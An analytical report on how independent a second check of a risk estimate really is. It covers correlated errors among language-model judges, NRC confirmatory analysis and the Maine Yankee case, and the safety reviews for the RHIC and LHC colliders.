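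In one reasonably plausible example, the second leg cut doubt about the claim to a third of its original level. If the original doubt is small, that corresponds to a β of about a third. When two legs each leave 10 per cent doubt, multiplying those figures to get 1 per cent is likely to understate the remaining doubt.

Littlewood and Wright also found that a second leg can reduce confidence even when it supports the claim completely. An invented case shows one way this could happen. Suppose that an expert sees a 10 per cent chance that the specification has a gap. If it has none, the tests already run are enough to show that the system is safe. If it has one, the tests are worthless and the system is unsafe half the time. The expert's doubt is 10 per cent of one half, or 5 per cent. Now the proof succeeds. Proofs are easier against a specification with a gap, so the expert had expected success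 90 per cent of the time with a gap and 50 per cent without one. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a gap is now

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 1/6

and the expert's doubt has risen to 8.3 per cent. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether this happens when real experts judge real systems. But a risk estimate that passes a check very easily should at least prompt the question of whether the check left out the difficult part.

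### AI systems as checkers

Several language models can check a risk estimate and vote on whether it is correct. The more often they make the same mistakes, the less the extra votes add to the first model's check.

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guesses. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when different companies had built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per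 cent, although at least one model answered correctly on 98 per cent of the questions.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had recent GPT, Claude and Grok models judge which of two answers was better. Each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but pairs of them were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. At an error rate of about 8 per cent, this means that when one model was wrong, a second was also wrong about 60 per cent of the time. The second model would therefore have exposed only about 40 per cent of the first one's mistakes, which is much worse than Knight and Leveson's students did.

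A standard formula converts the average correlation between judges' errors, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The correlation among these three models was 0.56, so together they were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and found they were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 out of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such question. However, the answer counted as correct was the majority view of 100 people, who disagreed on some questions, so some of the shared mistakes may be defensible readings.

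Forecasting is closer to what a risk estimate requires. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of older GPT, Claude and Gemini models. The correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3, but those figures come from other research, so the comparison is rough. Some of the correlation between models is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

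A checker from a different model family usually does better, but the advantage varies. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on mathematics, logic and factual questions. Checking helped most when the checker came from a different family and least when a model checked its own answers. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Hossain and colleagues, however, found almost no difference among leading models, whose errors correlated at 0.42 across companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation fell to 0.07 when they paired a leading model with a much weaker one, but the weaker models made many more mistakes. A mixed panel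 of 11 was right less often than the three best models.

A second calculation is more independent of the first if it uses a different model than if it only uses a different prompt. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Changing the prompt barely changed which tests the programs failed. Majority voting among programs from different models gave 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have given, compared with about 25 per cent for programs from a single model. Shared failures were more common on unusual inputs, which is worrying for risk estimates because catastrophes tend to start from unusual conditions.

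None of these experiments used a real risk estimate, so their figures can't be applied directly to one. They do suggest that when a developer's own model checks an estimate the model helped write, the check is little more than a repeat of the first calculation. It isn't independent in interests or method, and usually not in data either. Several leading models from different companies make a better check, but unanimous agreement among them should count as only one or two independent opinions.

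Developers could measure how much their checkers overlap by planting known errors and counting those that every checker misses. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, did this with 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by a Claude model. Two reviews by that model in fresh sessions found 42.7 per cent of the errors. One review by it plus one by another company's model found 56.7 per cent, so about 43 per cent escaped both. The experiment could not show whether the gain came from the second model being different or from its being a better reviewer, because two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair. Some of the records for the original model also had uncertain origins.

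## Reactor safety: everything is verified, some of it is recalculated

Reactor operators and nuclear regulators have checked risk estimates for half a century, under written rules on who does the checking and when a calculation should be repeated. They mainly check the operator's *safety assessment*, the analysis meant to show that a plant can run without unacceptable radiation risks. It includes computer simulations of accidents such as a burst cooling pipe, and usually a *probabilistic risk assessment*, which estimates how often some chain of failures would damage the reactor's core.

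### The operator checks first

The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose safety standards many countries build into their own rules, makes the operator responsible for the first check. Under Requirement 21 of GSR Part 4, its standard on safety assessment, the operator must arrange an independent verification before using the assessment or sending it to the regulator. The verifiers must be qualified people who did not produce the assessment. They review all of it to see whether it is comprehensive, then make much more detailed spot checks on the parts that matter most to the radiation risk. They must also check whether any source of risk is missing from the assessment. The level of detail of their review depends on how much harm the plant could do.

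The regulator then does a separate verification, which the operator can't count as its own. Without that rule, an operator could submit careless work and leave the regulator to find the mistakes.

The American rule on design checks is Criterion III of Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, part of the federal regulations on reactor licensing. *Design Control*, a booklet by Lara, Tifft and colleagues for inspectors at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reprints the rule in full. The rule covers accident analysis as well as hardware. The checkers can review the design, do an alternate or simplified calculation, or run tests. They must not be the original designers, but they "may be from the same organization". A company that relies on testing alone to check a feature must test a prototype under the most adverse conditions in the design.

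A company can therefore satisfy Criterion III without recalculating anything or hiring anyone from outside. The simplified calculation that the rule allows as an option can still catch large errors. An engineer who works out on one page how fast the water in a core boils away can't confirm a computed temperature to within 50 degrees, but would probably notice an error as large as the factor of 4.45 that destroyed the Mars Climate Orbiter. The checker and the designer may have the same boss, so independence of interests has to come from the regulator.

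### When the regulator recalculates

NRC staff review what applicants submit, and they may also run a *confirmatory analysis*, a calculation of their own to test the applicant's result. NRC's *Confirmatory Analysis Job Aid* (2016), a short guide for staff who reviewed new reactors, gives four occasions for one:

- The design has novel features, and the NRC has too little experience of approving anything like them.
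- The applicant departs from a method that NRC guidance accepts, and its justification raises fundamental concerns.
- The staff find it necessary to confirm how the applicant expects some part of the plant to respond to an accident.
- The staff find it necessary to confirm that the applicant has followed NRC guidance and regulations.

The last two leave almost everything to judgement, so the guide lists factors to weigh, including how important the equipment is to safety, how far the result is from the limit, how cautious the applicant's assumptions are, how well the staff understand those assumptions, and whether the NRC has already approved the applicant's method. If the predicted fuel temperature is hundreds of degrees below the limit, even a fairly bad mistake may not matter.

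NRC staff who want to run a confirmatory analysis, meaning their own calculation to check the applicant's, should get approval from their branch chief, who manages their unit. They should explain why they could not rely on the application or why their own calculation would be more effective. Even where the NRC's standard review plan calls for a confirmatory analysis, staff should not run one just to be cautious or to follow the plan to the letter. When they do run one, they should recalculate a sample of the applicant's cases.

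The guide also warns against recalculating a value that the NRC has already approved for a similar design. Skipping the recalculation saves staff time, but an error in the first approval will then pass into every later design that relies on it.

Confirmatory analysis covers several of the checks in this report's first section. In one version, staff enter the design parameters from the application in a different computer program and compare the answers. This tests the applicant's method but not the inputs. In another, they inspect the applicant's input and output files, which is closer to a review. Staff should use realistic assumptions in their own calculations. Applicants often use pessimistic ones, and a realistic calculation can show whether those assumptions leave as much room for error as the applicant believes.

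When the staff's answer differs significantly from the applicant's, the staff must send the applicant a formal request for an explanation, and they may base their conclusion only on what the applicant puts on the official record. These rules are sensible because the staff's calculation may be wrong, and because they keep the applicant responsible for the safety case.

### New fuel and thin data

*Accident-tolerant fuel* is reactor fuel designed to survive a loss of cooling for longer than standard fuel. Some versions have a thin chromium coating on the metal tubes that hold the uranium. NRC's *Independent Confirmatory Calculations* gives the reason for recalculating more of the analysis for such fuel. Programs that simulate it will probably be based on less data than those for existing fuel, so their results will be more uncertain, and that uncertainty could use up the margin between the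 predicted conditions and the safety limit.

The NRC limits the temperature of the fuel tubes in a loss-of-coolant accident to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. Suppose, for illustration, that a simulation predicts 1,900 degrees for both an old fuel and a new one. If the prediction for the old fuel has a standard deviation of 100 degrees, the limit is three standard deviations away, and the chance of exceeding it is about 0.1 per cent, assuming a normal distribution. If the standard deviation for the new fuel is 200 degrees because there is less data on it, the limit is only one and a half standard deviations away, and the chance is about 7 per cent. A mistake of 100 degrees would therefore matter much more for the new fuel, even though the best estimates are identical.

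The NRC has its own programs for these calculations, including FAST for the behaviour of fuel, TRACE for the flow of water and heat, and MELCOR for accidents in which the core melts. These give the staff an independent method, but independent data are harder to get. The NRC has taken what it can from the public literature and is working with the Department of Energy, an industry research institute and the fuel makers to obtain more. If a fuel maker has mismeasured the strength of its coated tubes and the NRC uses the same measurement, their calculations will agree but be wrong.

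### A second risk model for every plant

The NRC also keeps a second estimate of the probability of core damage, from its own *standardized plant analysis risk* (SPAR) models of American plants. These do much the same job as the operators' probabilistic risk assessments. A model of this kind starts with an event such as the loss of outside power, follows the ways in which the plant's defences could fail, and multiplies the probabilities along each path. For example, with invented numbers,

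0.03 per year (outside power fails) × 0.001 (the backup generators fail) × 0.1 (the crew can't connect a portable pump in time) = 3 × 10^-6 per year

Adding up all the paths gives the yearly frequency of core damage.

Every path depends on *success criteria*, which state what equipment has to work, and for how long, to keep the core safe. If the criteria require one pump when the reactor needs two, the calculated risk will be wrong even if the arithmetic is right. In *Confirmatory Thermal-Hydraulic Analysis to Support Specific Success Criteria* (2020), NRC staff and contractors tested the criteria for Duane Arnold, a plant in Iowa, by simulating accidents there with MELCOR.

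The simulations confirmed many of the SPAR model's assumptions and exposed some gaps. The model left out a small pump that, at the higher flow rate it reaches after a shutdown, could supply enough water by itself in some accidents. It also left out portable emergency equipment that could prevent core damage. Both omissions make the estimated risk too high. But the model also did not account for whether a particular water tank was available. Without that tank, long-term cooling by the high-pressure pumps was "questionable at best", so this omission could make the estimate too low.

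The NRC uses its own SPAR models to judge how serious incidents and inspection findings are, so its staff need not rely on the operator's risk estimate. The models come close to an independent assessment, but the NRC also checks them against the industry's models. This comparison catches mistakes in both sets of models, but it may also make them less independent of each other.

### The first big estimate and its error bars

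The *Reactor Safety Study*, which the NRC published in 1975, was the first full estimate of this kind. A team under Norman Rasmussen, an MIT engineer, put the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The study's summary compared the risk to the public from 100 reactors with the risk from falling meteorites. It gave the uncertainty in the accident probabilities as roughly a factor of five either way.

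Critics disputed the study's numbers, and the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group, which reported in 1978, criticised the study without producing its own estimate. It could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but it concluded that the error bounds were, in general, "greatly understated".

One of the group's targets was the way the study handled parts that might fail together. Rasmussen's team calculated the chance of joint failure if the parts were independent, calculated it again as if one failure always brought the other, and used the geometric mean of the two. For two parts that each fail one time in a thousand, this gives

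√(10^-6 × 10^-3) ≈ 3 × 10^-5

In the last section's terms, about 3 per cent of failures are shared (β ≈ 0.03). That may be right for some pairs of parts, but the figure comes from the formula and does not depend on the equipment. A real pair could be ten times better or worse.

Lewis's group still approved of the study's basic method and wanted the NRC to use it more, especially to find weak points in plants. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and stopped treating the overall risk figure as reliable. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, after coolant escaped through a stuck valve and the operators misread what was happening. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, so the method that Lewis's group defended turned out to be more useful than the overall risk figure.

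### Many teams, one problem

Lewis's group judged that the error bounds were too narrow but did not measure how wide they should have been. One way to find out is to give several teams the same problem. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, in Italy, organised four such exercises, on the reliability of systems, failures with a common cause, human error and whole accident sequences. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) summarises all four. *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987) describes the one on common causes, in which ten teams analysed part of the emergency water supply of the Grohnde reactor in Germany.

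The exercise on human error shows most clearly where the differences came from. *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008) reviews it in detail. Fifteen teams from industry, regulators and research institutes each estimated how likely the staff of a German plant were to make mistakes. All the teams had the same procedures, descriptions of the control panels and video of people doing the work.

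For a set of routine tests, the organisers first let each team work in its own way. The teams divided the task so differently that nobody could compare their answers. The organisers then specified two mistakes and told everyone to use the same two methods, but the estimates still covered a wide range. Finally, they supplied every step of the analysis for a single mistake, the failure to notice that a valve had not closed, and asked only for its probability. The range narrowed, but considerable differences remained. Some teams using the same handbook looked up the number in different tables, and teams that used the same table often chose different rows.

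Many estimates were still several orders of magnitude apart after the organisers had removed the differences in modelling. In a risk model, such differences change the result proportionally. If one team gives the crew in the invented power failure a one in ten chance of failing to connect the pump, and another gives it one in a thousand, their estimates for that path differ by a factor of 100, even if they agree about everything else.

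Boring and colleagues fairly criticise the exercise for comparing single numbers without their uncertainty ranges, some of which might have overlapped, and for having no record of real errors to show which team was closest. A later British test had observed error rates, from plants or simulators, for nearly all of its 30 tasks. Thirty analysts, ten for each of three methods, estimated the rates, and on average 72 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true rate. That is accurate enough to separate a common mistake from a rare one, but not to support an argument that depends on a factor of two. The tasks were also mostly maintenance work, which is easier to predict than a crew's diagnosis of an emergency.

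In *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study*, Forester, Liao and colleagues (2016) gave each method to more than one team to separate the effect of the analyst from that of the method. They then compared the predictions with what real crews did in the simulator of an American plant. Much of the variation arose before the calculations began. For instance, analysts formed different impressions from interviews with the plant's trainers and made different estimates of how long the crew would need.

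Teams seem to agree more on which dangers matter than on how likely they are. In a later exercise, seven European teams assessed an ammonia storage plant. They defined terms like "likely event" differently and ranked the dangerous scenarios differently, but they all identified the same scenarios as the most important. A buyer of a second risk assessment can probably rely more on its list of dangers than on its estimate of the total risk.

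### The analyst as a source of error

The results of accident simulations can also vary widely, as the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Good Practices for User Effect Reduction* (1998) described, even though simulations look more objective than estimates of human error because they rest on physics and large computer programs. The agency runs exercises called International Standard Problems, in which teams use computer programs, or "codes", to simulate an experiment on a test rig. In several of these exercises, users modelled the same experiment with the same code and got widely varying results, whichever code they used. Specialists use the term *user effect* for any difference between calculations that use the same version of a code and the same plant specifications.

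The main codes of the time treated a reactor largely as a network of one-dimensional pipes and boxes. A real reactor vessel is three-dimensional, and users had to decide how to divide it up when there was more than one reasonable way. Users also chose between physical models, estimated pressure losses and sometimes overrode the code's time steps. An earlier review had concluded that users had a dominant effect on the predicted behaviour. Later exercises showed that newer codes had not drastically reduced this effect, although experts had expected them to. In 2001 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the independent experts who advise the NRC, worried that codes might not be good enough to support the decisions the NRC had to make.

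The user effect makes a second calculation more valuable in one way, because another analyst can expose a questionable choice even when using the same code. This works only if the second analyst builds the plant model from the plant's drawings, because the applicant's input file already contains the applicant's choices.

Analysts can also adjust uncertain inputs until the output matches a known answer. The OECD report warned that this can give the right answer for the wrong reasons, because errors cancel out. A checker who has seen the applicant's result could easily do the same without meaning to, so would be wise to calculate first. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Progress in NEA working group analysis of experiment* describes a more recent agency exercise on ruptured steam-generator tubes, which had an "open" phase in which teams could improve their calculations after seeing the measurements.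 Reducing the user effect was still one of the exercise's aims.

### Maine Yankee

The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, approved a code for the Maine Yankee reactor and then failed to check how the operator used it. *Response to OIG Event Inquiry 96-04S Regarding Maine Yankee* (Thompson, 1997) gave the NRC's commissioners a staff report on what had gone wrong.

The plant's first licence allowed it to produce 2,440 megawatts of heat. The NRC raised the limit to 2,630 megawatts in 1978 and 2,700 in 1989, each time relying on the same older analysis of the emergency cooling system. After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC worried that a small leak might be more dangerous than a large one. In 1980 it told operators to justify or revise their calculations for small leaks, and then to submit results for their own plants.

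Yankee Atomic, an engineering company that acted for Maine Yankee's operator, submitted a code called RELAP5YA to the NRC in 1982. The NRC approved it for the plant in January 1989, with conditions. That May, someone at Maine Yankee told the NRC's project manager by telephone that the operator would use the code for the next load of fuel. The project manager wrote back that this "constitutes implementation" and closed the matter without asking the NRC's technical staff to review the decision.

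The operator did not use the code for that load. It first applied the code to the plant in 1993, in a way that broke the NRC's conditions, and did not send the NRC the results. The NRC learned of the problem on 4 December 1995, from anonymous allegations that Yankee Atomic had knowingly done inadequate analyses to support the power increases. NRC staff visited the company that month and found that the analysis of small leaks did not meet the regulations. On 3 January 1996 the NRC limited the plant, which was already shut for repairs, to its original 2,440 megawatts.

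When the NRC staff looked back at their reviews of emergency-cooling methods, they found that reviewers had asked many detailed questions, and they judged the depth of review adequate. But the NRC had approved two methods, including RELAP5YA, without seeing a sample application, and problems had since turned up in both. The staff also found no record that anyone had checked whether companies were meeting the conditions attached to approvals. The NRC's inspector general found that the staff did not know until December 1995 that Maine Yankee had broken five of those conditions, and criticised their general reliance on the operator.

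A reviewer who had asked for the plant's analysis and checked it against the list of conditions would have found the problem without recalculating anything, at a small fraction of the cost of a new simulation. The case also weakens one of the 2016 guide's reasons for not recalculating, that the applicant uses an approved method. That reason is good only if someone has confirmed that the applicant is using the method as approved.

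### Faster licensing in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months and to set fixed deadlines for licences, including 18 months for applications to build and operate a reactor, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). The order itself, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, also reduces the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the minimum its legal duties require and limits the focus of its licensing reviews to issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". The committee had taken part in about half of the reviews of emergency-cooling methods that the staff examined after Maine Yankee.

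The NRC has since cut its estimates of the time and staff needed for reviews by at least 15 per cent, and is trying out AI tools to help its reviewers. In April the NRC (2026) proposed a rule that would let reviewers use design information from reactors that the Department of Energy or the military has demonstrated. Results from a working reactor can be better evidence than another simulation. But the NRC would depend partly on another agency's checks, and the Department of Energy also promotes nuclear power.

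In March, NRC officials were confident that they would meet the 23 November 2026 deadline for the new rules (Nuclear News, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, 2026). By May, the commission had finished five of the 27 planned rules and proposed seven more (American Nuclear Society, *Nuclear EOs*, 2026). Power Magazine reported that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, conceded that some final rules would be late but denied that the staff were rushing. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), which supports the aim of faster licensing, warned in July that the changes must not damage public confidence in the NRC's independent oversight.

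It is unclear whether NRC staff now recalculate less than they used to. They could do so without any rule change, because confirmatory analysis was already optional, took staff time and needed a manager's approval. A reviewer with a fixed deadline has more reason to accept the applicant's figure. But the designs now arriving strengthen the case for recalculating, because the first reason the NRC's guide gives for doing so is novel features with little regulatory history. For example, the NRC has issued a construction permit for TerraPower's Natrium plant, which is cooled by liquid sodium, while every commercial reactor now running in the United States is cooled by water.

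## Particle colliders: safety reviews of a catastrophe nobody could test

Nuclear engineers can check their calculations against test rigs, simulators and past accidents. Particle physicists had no such checks when people asked whether a new collider might destroy the Earth, because the only direct test was to switch it on. They also had no regulator to recalculate their figures. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016) describes how American law leaves government laboratories to judge for themselves whether their experiments are safe enough.

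### Igniting the atmosphere

Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, scientists at Los Alamos worried that the explosion might start a fusion reaction in the air and burn up the atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the analysis and concluded that the reaction would not spread, because heated air would lose energy by radiation faster than fusing nitrogen could supply it.

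Kent (2000), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds their argument convincing. He also notes that they saw a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in a more complicated way than they had allowed for, and that they thought further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. They gave no probability of disaster, and nobody could derive one from their results.

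In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project. She reported that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. As far as Kent knows, Compton never corrected her. In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, where the three-in-a-million figure came from. Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

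Compton's figure had no argument behind it, so reviewers had no calculation to repeat. They could only ask where the figure came from, which is the simplest form of review, and nobody got an answer for 41 years. The figure does suggest how much risk Compton thought the war justified. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone comes to about 7,000 expected deaths.

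### Two bounds on a strangelet disaster

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory was built to smash gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. In 1999, before it started, a reader of *Scientific American* asked whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it could not, but that it might produce *strangelets*, hypothetical lumps of matter containing "strange" quarks, which ordinary nuclei lack. He thought a disaster implausible, but the press reported the possibility.

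Kent lists the conditions for a strangelet to destroy the Earth. Strange matter would have to be stable. Some strangelets would have to be negatively charged, since positively charged ones would repel nuclei. RHIC would have to be able to make them. A strangelet would then have to survive being slowed down by ordinary matter and absorb one nucleus after another until it had consumed the planet. Physicists generally find the theoretical arguments against the first three conditions convincing, but if those three held, the rest would be plausible.

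Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to assess the danger. Their report is usually known by its first author, Wit Busza. Arnon Dar and two colleagues at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, wrote a separate paper. Both groups had theoretical reasons to think RHIC safe, and both added a *cosmic-ray argument* based on collisions that happen in nature. Cosmic rays are particles, some of them heavy nuclei, that travel through space at close to the speed of light, and they have been colliding with things for billions of years. If these collisions made dangerous strangelets at more than a certain rate, astronomers would see the damage. The absence of such damage limits how likely a disaster can be per collision, and multiplying that limit by the number of collisions planned at RHIC gives an upper bound on RHIC's total risk.

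Busza's group argued from the survival of the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays and has lasted 4.5 billion years. But any strangelet made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would be moving fast and might break up before it could do any harm, whereas a head-on collision at RHIC could leave one almost at rest. Dar's group therefore considered cosmic rays that hit each other in space. Any strangelets they produced would gradually slow down and end up inside newly forming stars, which they would destroy. Astronomers know roughly how often stars explode, and this limits how many strangelets there can be.

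The two independent assessments of this question had different weaknesses. The Moon calculation relied on iron nuclei because gold is too rare among cosmic rays, but a gold nucleus is more than three times as heavy as an iron one. Busza's group admitted that the lunar limits did not apply under RHIC's exact conditions and the worst assumption about speeds, and referred readers to Dar's paper for that case. But Johnson reports Kent's objection that Dar's bound fails if strangelets typically last between a millionth of a second and a million years. They would then last long enough to wreck the Earth, but almost none would reach a star.

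The two groups were less independent in other ways. Both relied on evidence from cosmic rays and had to guess how a kind of matter nobody had seen would behave. Both also had a stake in the answer. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner pointed out that everyone on Brookhaven's panel either planned to work on RHIC or wanted its results, and CERN was planning a similar experiment.

### What a reader with a calculator found

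Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, reviewed the two papers without doing new strangelet physics. He asked whether their upper bounds on the risk would be reassuring if the true risk were that high, and multiplied each bound by the world population of six billion.

| Bound for ten years of RHIC | Chance of disaster | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Dar, main bound | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
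| Busza, first version, least cautious assumptions | 2 in 10 billion | about 1 |
| Busza, first version, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 10,000 | 600,000 |
| Busza, revised version, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

Dar's group had called their bound "safe and stringent". Kent replied that no government would authorise a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. He added that standard risk analysis treats a small chance of killing everyone as at least as bad as certainly killing the expected number of people. Alvaro De Rújula, one of Dar's co-authors, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population.

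Dar's figure is an upper bound, so the 120 deaths are not a forecast. Kent stresses that the risk is exactly zero if current theory is correct, but he argues that the bound alone does not show that the experiment is safe.

In their first version, Busza's group wrote that a bound near 1 in 10,000 still left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent could not believe that they meant it, and in 2015 he suggested how they might have gone wrong. On their most cautious assumptions, if RHIC were almost certain to cause a disaster, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon. More generally, if p is the chance of disaster at RHIC, the chance that the Moon would have survived is

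P(Moon survives) = e^(−10,000p)

The Moon's survival is overwhelming evidence against a p close to 1, which would have left it almost no chance of surviving. But it is hardly any evidence against a p of 1 in 10,000, because the Moon would then have had a 37 per cent chance of surviving. With 95 per cent confidence, one could claim only that p was below about 1 in 3,300.

Dar's group made a related mistake when they wrote that, by their bound, it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. They had bounded the risk of catastrophe at 2 in a billion per year, which over 500 million years allows one expected catastrophe, or a 63 per cent chance of at least one.

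After Kent's criticism, Busza's group refined their calculation and tightened the bounds tenfold. They removed the word "comfortable" and wrote that they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. As Kent understood it, the government had approved RHIC based partly on the first version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again. In April 2003, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the uncorrected report.

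Kent had also miscopied the 1 in 10,000 as 1 in 5,000, and the mistake went into the published version of his paper. Johnson, a law professor, repeated it in an article. Some years later he tried to derive the figure from Busza's paper, failed, and wrote to Kent, who corrected it in July 2015. Johnson found the error by trying to recompute the figure, after peer reviewers and more than a decade of readers had missed it.

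The correction contains another error. Kent added that nobody could derive a bound better than e^(−1), or about 0.37, times the stated one. For a stated bound of 1 in 100,000, that is about 1 in 272,000, but his note gives 1 in 36,788 because he multiplied 100,000 by 0.37 instead of dividing. Johnson applied the same reasoning to the first version and got 1 in 3,679 instead of about 1 in 27,000. Neither error affects Kent's argument, but both men were checking figures closely at the time, and Johnson repeated Kent's mistake along with his method.

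In 2005, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out a deeper flaw. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so even if cosmic rays regularly destroyed worlds, the survivors would see much the same evidence of safety as we do. The Earth's survival is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom avoided this problem by using the Earth's age. If disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that the risk from accelerators was below one in a trillion per year.

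Their review found the missing step and led to a new calculation, which supported the original conclusion. But as Ord and colleagues point out, RHIC had by then been running for five years with a flawed argument for its safety. The new bound depends on a model of when planets form and on parts of Busza's analysis, so an error in those parts could affect both the original result and the new one.

Busza's group had assessed ten years of mostly gold collisions at RHIC. According to Johnson, nobody had done a new safety assessment by 2016, although the collider was then in its fifteenth year, had also collided copper and uranium nuclei, and could produce many times more collisions than its original design allowed.

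### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

In 1999 Busza's group also considered black holes and dismissed them. Their rough calculation put RHIC so far short of the necessary energy that they saw no point in refining it, and they called a dangerous accelerator "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. Two years later, theorists worked out that if space has extra hidden dimensions, gravity could be much stronger at very short distances, and CERN's next machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), might produce a black hole every second. Busza's group had missed this possibility because they assumed three dimensions of space, as almost anyone would have, not because their arithmetic was wrong.

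*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) gives a critical history of what followed. CERN asked six scientists, one of them its own employee, to study the LHC's safety. They reported in 2003 that under the new theory the LHC would produce black holes, but these would evaporate almost at once. Stephen Hawking had predicted in the 1970s that black holes give off radiation and lose mass, and that small ones do so fastest. Most physicists accept this, but nobody has observed it. In 2004 William Unruh, whose work had helped establish the idea, wrote with a colleague that it "remains an open question" whether real black holes radiate. Unruh later said that the LHC's critics had missed his point, and that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate.

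CERN set up a second group in 2007 to update the 2003 report. One member, Michelangelo Mangano, wrote a paper with Steven Giddings of the University of California, Santa Barbara, who had been one of the first to predict black holes at the LHC. They asked what would happen if Hawking were wrong and these black holes did not evaporate, and they gave a series of arguments, each meant to hold if the one before it failed.

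Several physical theories imply that tiny black holes decay quickly. Even if they were stable, we would probably have seen their effects already. Most would start out with an electric charge, and charged ones made by cosmic rays would slow down and stop inside the Earth. Billions would have collected there by now without destroying it. Black holes from the LHC would be dangerous only if they were stable and also lost their charge, because then those made by cosmic rays would pass through the Earth while the slower ones from the LHC stayed inside it.

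This second layer is well chosen because a failure of the first makes it more likely to hold, whereas shared errors usually make layers fail together. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) explain in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, the report of CERN's second group, that black holes lose charge by a process very similar to Hawking radiation. If Hawking were wrong, that process would probably fail too, and the black holes would keep their charge, as the second layer requires.

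The third layer of the argument covers the case where black holes are stable and neutral after all. Giddings and Mangano calculated how fast one would grow inside the Earth. It would need billions of years to do any harm if space and time have seven or more dimensions, but perhaps only 300,000 years if they have five. For the faster cases, they looked for objects dense enough to stop even a neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray, and settled on eight white dwarfs, the compact remains of burnt-out stars. If the LHC could make dangerous black holes, cosmic rays would also have made them in these stars, and the black holes would have destroyed the stars long ago. Johnson points out that the data for five of the eight came from a single paper, by researchers who almost certainly did not expect an argument about the Earth's safety to depend on it.

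Ellis and colleagues put more emphasis on a simpler comparison with cosmic rays. More than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy have struck the Earth since it formed. The LHC's two largest detectors were expected to record about 2 × 10^17 collisions between them, so the Earth has already undergone the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes. This is good evidence against dangers that would not depend on the new particles' speed, such as a collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state. It doesn't cover neutral black holes that pass through the planet, which Ellis and colleagues discuss separately.

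### Who checked the checkers

According to Johnson, all five members of the second group were CERN theorists, although a later version of their report lists one at an institute in Moscow. They relied on a paper that one of them had co-written. The Scientific Policy Committee, which advises CERN's governing council, then reviewed and endorsed both documents. Johnson asks what people would think of a drug company that sold a product after a safety assessment by five of its own employees.

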